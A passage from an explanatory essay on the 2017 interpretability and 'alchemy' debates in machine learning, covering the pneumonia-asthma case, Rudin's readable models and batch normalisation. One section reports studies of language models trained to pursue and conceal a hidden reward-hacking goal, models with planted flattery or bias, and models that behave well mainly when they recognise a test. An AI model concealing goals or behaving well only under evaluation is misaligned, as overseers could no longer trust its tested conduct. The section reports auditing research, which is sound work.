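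Suppose that 5% of patients have asthma and that sending them home raises their death rate from 5% to 15%. In the trial, 1,000 patients follow the network's advice and 1,000 follow the doctors'. Each group has 50 asthmatics, so the network's advice causes five extra deaths. But each group would have about 110 deaths anyway, and the difference between the groups varies by about 14 through chance alone, so five extra deaths would go unnoticed.

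The number of patients needed in each group for a gap of d between two death rates, p₁ and p₂, to reach twice its standard error is roughly

n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

For all patients, d is 0.005 and n is more than 30,000. For asthmatics alone, d is 0.10 and n is 70, and a hospital would need about 1,400 patients in each group to include that many asthmatics. Researchers who didn't know to look at asthmatics would need a trial more than twenty times as large.

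They could routinely check every subgroup, but the 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, and about fifty of those would look suspicious by chance. Reading a model beforehand cuts the list to a few patterns that a doctor finds implausible. It doesn't replace the trial, because a doctor may be wrong about which patterns are dangerous.

The asthma case thus supports Caruana against anyone who relies on held-out tests, but less strongly against LeCun, who had proper trials in mind. Lipton's answer about people also fits the case. A doctor who sends an asthmatic to intensive care can explain that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a colleague can check this against what is known about lungs, but nobody could get a comparable reason from the network.

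LeCun was right on the question as worded, because interpretability isn't necessary for all machine learning. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already given examples where it adds little, such as postcode sorting. The statistician who criticised LeCun also agreed that a program for playing Go doesn't need it, since the program can easily generate endless games. The answer changes when test cases are scarce or each failure hurts somebody. Rare failures are especially hard to rule out by testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. This problem applies directly to self-driving cars, the organisers' example.

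The attendee wrote afterwards that the debate had left out research debt. Chris Olah and Shan Carter had used that term for the understanding that researchers fail to build up or pass on as they go, by analogy with untidy software that becomes harder to extend. A poorly understood model may work well today and still slow down the people who have to improve it. That is a reason for researchers to study their models, though not for a hospital to refuse a well-tested one.

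### Did accuracy have to cost clarity?

Both sides could assume that people sometimes have to choose between an accurate model and a readable one. In a 2018 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana said that the most accurate models are usually hard to understand and the most intelligible ones are usually less accurate. In Caruana's view, this limited how accurate a model hospitals could safely use. A competition launched at the symposium soon tested the assumption.

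The credit-scoring company FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and several universities. Entrants received anonymised records of about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes, and had to predict who would fall seriously behind on repayments. The organisers expected them to build a black box and then explain it. Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University decided a black box was unnecessary for this data and submitted a readable model instead. It grouped the features into small sub-scores, such as one for missed payments, and combined these into an overall risk. The team found it about as accurate as the best black boxes they could train. IBM researchers won first prize with another readable method, based on short rules, and FICO gave the Duke team a separate recognition award.

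*Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), by Rudin and Joanna Radin, describes the announcement of the results in Montreal in December 2018. The audience had to imagine needing cancer surgery and choose between a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15% chance of killing the patient, and a robot that could explain nothing but had a 2% chance. All but one of the voters chose the robot. Rudin and Radin objected that nobody had asked why the robot couldn't be both accurate and understandable, or on which patients the 2% had been measured. The second objection is the same as Caruana's point about asthma. If the 2% came from patients whom doctors had treated differently, it could be badly wrong for the person choosing.

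In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued more generally that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of previous arrests, careful work usually yields a readable model about as accurate as any other. Her best-known example predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

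She also argued that post-hoc explanations can't be fully faithful. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, people could use it in place of the black box. If it matches on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell whether his case is one of them. In one of her illustrations, the saliency map explaining why a photograph shows a husky looks much like the map explaining why it might show a flute.

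The argument is strong against imitations of a whole model and weaker against partial explanations. For example, "This score ignores the applicant's postcode" can be true without telling anyone how to compute the score. A readable model also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a short rule about young men may be accurate and still unfair. But Rudin's advice looks right for the asthma case. The readable model of 2015 matched or beat its rivals, so a hospital had nothing to gain from the network.

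Her claim applies to much less of machine learning now than it did in 2019. Nobody has built a readable substitute for a large language model, so developers who want to find hidden faults in such a model have to test it or inspect its network.

### Testing and inspection in language models

Anthropic tested this directly in 2025. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a concealed goal. Language models are often trained using a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The researchers gave their model invented reports of 52 flaws in reward models, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of these flaws and not to admit doing so. The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit.

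Four teams who didn't know the goal then had three days to find out what was wrong. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams combined several techniques, including searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts people can try to label.

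This is good evidence that auditors with full access can find a fault that auditors limited to conversation miss. It is weaker evidence that examining the network itself helps, because the same three teams also had the training data and may have found the fault largely by searching for suspicious documents. The sample is also small, with four teams and one artificial fault.

*AuditBench* (2026) covers far more cases and is less favourable to inspection. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours. An AI agent tried to identify them with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the network sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts and collected the answers. Some tools that produced useful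 evidence on their own didn't make the agent more successful, apparently because it used them badly or misread the results. On these models, LeCun's advice to test more thoroughly worked better than Caruana's advice to look inside.

However, planted behaviours are a favourable case for testing, because the right prompt will bring them out. Testing is harder when a model can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, well above chance, while the human comparison group reached 0.92. Unlike aspirin, which works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during one, and a larger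 test of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

Anthropic looked for this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model's output included a remark that it might be being tested. For the model's system card (2025), researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising artificial situations and suppressed them while repeating some of the tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of these tests. Its good conduct therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, although suppressing internal activity can also disturb a model in other ways. The researchers still measured the change by testing, but they had to look inside the network to find what to suppress.

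## Was the "alchemy" dispute the same argument?

The interpretability debate was LeCun's second public argument of the week. On 5 December 2017, Ali Rahimi had told the NIPS audience that machine learning had become a kind of alchemy. He was accepting the conference's test of time award for a 2007 paper he wrote with Benjamin Recht.

### The prize-winning paper

Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* sped up kernel machines, a family of methods that were popular before deep learning. A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new example with the training examples, using a function k(x, y), called a kernel, that scores how similar two examples are. Training one usually means computing the similarity of every pair of training examples, and 100,000 examples make about five billion pairs.

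The paper's method turns each example x into a short list of numbers z(x), chosen so that

k(x, y) ≈ z(x) · z(y)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For one common kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), the entries can have the form

zⱼ(x) = √(2/D) cos(ωⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Here D is the number of entries, ωⱼ is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, and bⱼ is a random angle. A single entry gives a poor estimate of similarity, but over many entries the products average out to the kernel. The typical error shrinks as 1/√D. With 1,000 entries it is about 0.03 at most, on a scale where identical examples score 1. A fast linear method can then learn from the short lists without computing the five billion similarities. Rahimi and Recht proved bounds on the error, and in their large-scale tests the linear methods beat the best kernel machines of the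 time.

So the method was a trick, but its inventors could explain why it worked and how far off it might be.

### The speech

Rahimi, who wrote the speech with Recht, complained that the field now relied on tricks that nobody could explain in this way. Alchemists had made useful discoveries too, but Rahimi did not want important systems to depend on such methods. Synced (2017) quoted him as wanting a society built on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy".

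Much of the evidence concerned gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In one example, a two-layer network had to learn a linear function of its inputs. The error fell quickly and then almost stopped falling, although the network had not reached a minimum. The function was badly conditioned, meaning some patterns in it were far stronger than others.

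An even simpler network shows how this can slow training. Suppose each layer has one weight, u and v, so that the network outputs uvx, and the right answer is ax. After one step of size η, the error e = a − uv becomes roughly

e × [1 − η(u² + v²)]

Near the solution, u² + v² is about 2a if u and v are equal. With η = 0.1, the error halves in about three steps for a strong pattern (a = 1) and about 350,000 steps for a weak one (a = 0.00001).

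Rahimi also described three cases in which a tiny change to the software had disrupted training. Critics checked these examples, and on 11 December Rahimi and Recht published corrections in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). One of the three was an ordinary bug. A change in rounding had turned a setting of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, from 0.999 into 1. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, 0.999 × (old average) + 0.001 × (new square), and divides by its square root. When 0.999 becomes 1, 0.001 becomes 0, so the average stays at its starting value of zero and the program divides by zero.

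The other two cases stood. In both, adding the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different solutions. The order matters because computers round the result of each operation. In standard double precision, for example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 comes to 1.

A colleague had also questioned the two-layer example because its condition number (the ratio of the strongest pattern to the weakest) was 10²⁰. Double-precision arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so rounding error might have caused the stall. Rahimi and Recht reduced the ratio to 10⁵, found similar behaviour and published the code.

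The speech's best-known target was batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google had introduced in 2015. For each unit in a layer, it takes the unit's values z over a small batch of training examples and replaces them with

γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the batch, and training sets γ and β. Networks with this step train faster and more reliably. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation was that it reduces "internal covariate shift": whenever the earlier layers change during training, the inputs to later layers change too, and the later layers have to keep adapting. Researchers widely repeated this, but Rahimi objected that nobody had tested it. According to the addendum, stage panic made Rahimi skip a sentence admitting that batch normalisation "works amazingly well in practice".

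### LeCun's reply

LeCun replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics, because theorists prefer simple problems until a complicated one has practical importance. He said that blaming engineers for the missing theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the founder of thermodynamics.

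LeCun also thought that Rahimi's attitude had already done harm. The error surface of a neural network can have many valleys, so nobody could guarantee that training would find a good one. According to LeCun, researchers therefore abandoned neural networks, which worked, for methods that came with proofs, and did so for more than ten years. He included "1957-style random feature methods" among these, an obvious dig at the prize-winning paper. He compared such researchers to someone who looks for lost car keys under the street light after losing them elsewhere. He thought that Rahimi should work on theory himself if he wanted more of it.

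In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi replied that a colleague had given him the same advice a year earlier, but that the task was too big for a small group. He agreed that alchemical methods were important and denied that the problem was a lack of theory. He thought newcomers found deep learning baffling because experts talked about entire models instead of small building blocks. He wanted the experts to pass on what they knew as "simple experiments, simple theorems".

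LeCun had answered a demand for theory that Rahimi denied making. The blog post *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) took much the same view, but also said that LeCun made good points about engineering. Rahimi and Recht were partly to blame. They had invoked a "rigor police" of four named researchers, a phrase they later admitted had backfired, and calling colleagues' work alchemy was likely to offend them. In the addendum, they explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, like those of a physicist who changes one thing at a time.

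Rahimi's complaint about batch normalisation was that people repeated an explanation nobody had checked. They could accept that complaint and still use the method. LeCun's history is a good defence of using a method before anyone can explain it, but it doesn't justify repeating an unchecked explanation.

### Why does batch normalisation work?

In 2018, Santurkar, Tsipras and two colleagues at MIT did the kind of experiment Rahimi wanted. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, they trained three versions of an image classifier. One had no batch normalisation and one had the usual kind. In the third, they added random noise after each normalisation step and changed the noise's distribution at every training step, so the later layers received constantly shifting inputs.

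The network with batch normalisation and added noise trained almost as well as the one with batch normalisation alone, and much better than the plain network, even though its layer inputs were less stable than the plain network's. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all. If batch normalisation worked by keeping layer inputs stable, the noise should have cancelled its benefit.

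The team also measured how much one layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers are updated, in case the original explanation was right about some other kind of shift. On this measure, networks with batch normalisation did no better than networks without it, and often did worse.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation instead makes the error surface smoother. A gradient gives the slope only at the current point. On a rough surface, the slope may be different a short distance away, so a large step can increase the error. In their classifier, batch normalisation made gradients much more consistent from one point to the next, by a factor of nearly 100 at some stages. Other ways of normalising also smoothed the surface and sped up training, even when they made the layers' inputs less stable.

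The experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation, at least where that means stable means and variances. The evidence for smoothing is weaker, because the same change might make the surface smoother but speed up training in some other way. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) also disproved a lemma about starting weights in the 2018 paper. Its counterexample is a one-neuron network whose weights start at the best values, (1, 3), which are no longer the best once batch normalisation is added. The title goes too far, since one counterexample shows only that batch normalisation doesn't always improve the starting point. The lemma was a side result, and the noise experiment doesn't depend on it.

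Later theory gives some support to the smoothing explanation. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) derives bounds under which normalisation can reduce the steepness of the error surface by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of normalisation steps. But *Stable Coresets via Posterior Sampling* (2025) still calls a full theoretical understanding of the stabilising effect an open question. The old explanation is still taught, and the main text of *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) introduces batch normalisation as a solution to internal covariate shift.

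Rahimi was right that the accepted explanation of batch normalisation needed testing. But engineers had used the technique successfully for three years with a doubtful explanation, as LeCun would have expected.

### Speculation presented as explanation

In 2018 Rahimi and colleagues repeated the call for better experiments in a short ICLR workshop paper. They argued that standards of evidence had not kept up with the pace of new results, and gave examples where this had slowed progress.

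That July, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt published a broader criticism, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They described four bad habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and using words loosely. Internal covariate shift was their main example of speculation. Ioffe and Szegedy had never specified how to measure the shift, yet a later paper called the problem "well-known". Lipton and Steinhardt also gave examples from their own papers, and they thanked both Rahimi and Ioffe for comments on a draft.

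For the second habit, they cited a study of language models that traced a series of published gains to better tuning, not to the new designs that researchers had credited. A well-tuned model of a type hardly changed since 1997 did better than all the new designs. The usual remedy is an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure the effect.

Some readers of the draft replied that researchers may learn more by working quickly and untidily than by working slowly and carefully. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledged that the 2012 paper that made deep learning famous for image recognition lent support to this view. It combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary, but the result was so important and the experiments so expensive that waiting might not have been worthwhile. Still, they argued that in many cases higher standards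 would take only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing.

### How well do researchers understand deep learning now?

Researchers still use Rahimi's word. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call current understanding "primitive" and write that training large models "remains more alchemy than science". But they are optimistic, because theory now explains some settings that developers used to find by trial and error.

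One of these is the learning rate, the size of each training step. When every step uses all the training data, researchers can describe training as a smooth descent with a penalty for sharply curved regions, and the learning rate sets the strength of the penalty. They haven't fully extended this to the methods developers mostly use, which take small batches and adapt their step sizes. Researchers also have a rule for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width, which lets developers tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. Developers can also use scaling laws to forecast a large model's final error from its size, data and computing power. These laws are patterns fitted to earlier training runs, and no theory can yet reliably predict their exponents.

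Simon and colleagues use LeCun's steam engine example as a reason to expect a theory. The progress they describe also fits what Rahimi asked for, since much of it comes from experiments on small, simple systems.

Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* why people call deep learning alchemy when medicine also uses treatments that nobody fully understands. Nguyen gives two reasons. One is that researchers in most sciences know at what level to look for an explanation, such as the cell or the molecule, but a network's behaviour may come from single units, the training method, the data or some combination. The other is that networks learn features that people cannot easily read. Nguyen says testing usually builds on an understanding of the system, but in AI it often has to replace it.

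### Two kinds of understanding

Nguyen's two reasons correspond roughly to the two disputes of December 2017. Rahimi and LeCun argued about why training methods work, while Caruana and LeCun argued about what a particular trained model does.

People can understand why a training method works without knowing what a particular model has learned, and vice versa. Mathematicians understand the training of logistic regression very well, but a logistic regression model in the pneumonia project still learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Similarly, a complete theory of batch normalisation would explain why a hospital's network trained quickly, but a doctor would still not know how asthma affects the network's predictions. Conversely, the teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 audit did not need to know why gradient descent works.

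The two subjects overlap in what Lipton called algorithmic transparency, such as a proof that training will reach a single solution. LeCun blamed the demand for this kind of guarantee for the years when researchers neglected neural networks. In that sense, he argued twice in one week against requiring a form of interpretability. He put performance first both times, although asking for careful trials is quite different from asking for a theory of training.

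Rahimi and Recht treated interpretability as a separate subject. Their addendum describes work on interpretability, fairness, ethics and safety as "complementary" to their own concern and equally important. Simon and colleagues expect interpretability and the theory of training to help each other. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that each feature a network has learned corresponds to one direction in its internal activity, and a theory of training might show when this is true. Interpretability researchers have also found specific things in trained networks for theorists to explain.

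The disputes also required different expertise. Santurkar and colleagues could test the explanation of batch normalisation without knowing anything about the images their network classified, but recognising that the asthma rule was dangerous required knowledge of pneumonia.
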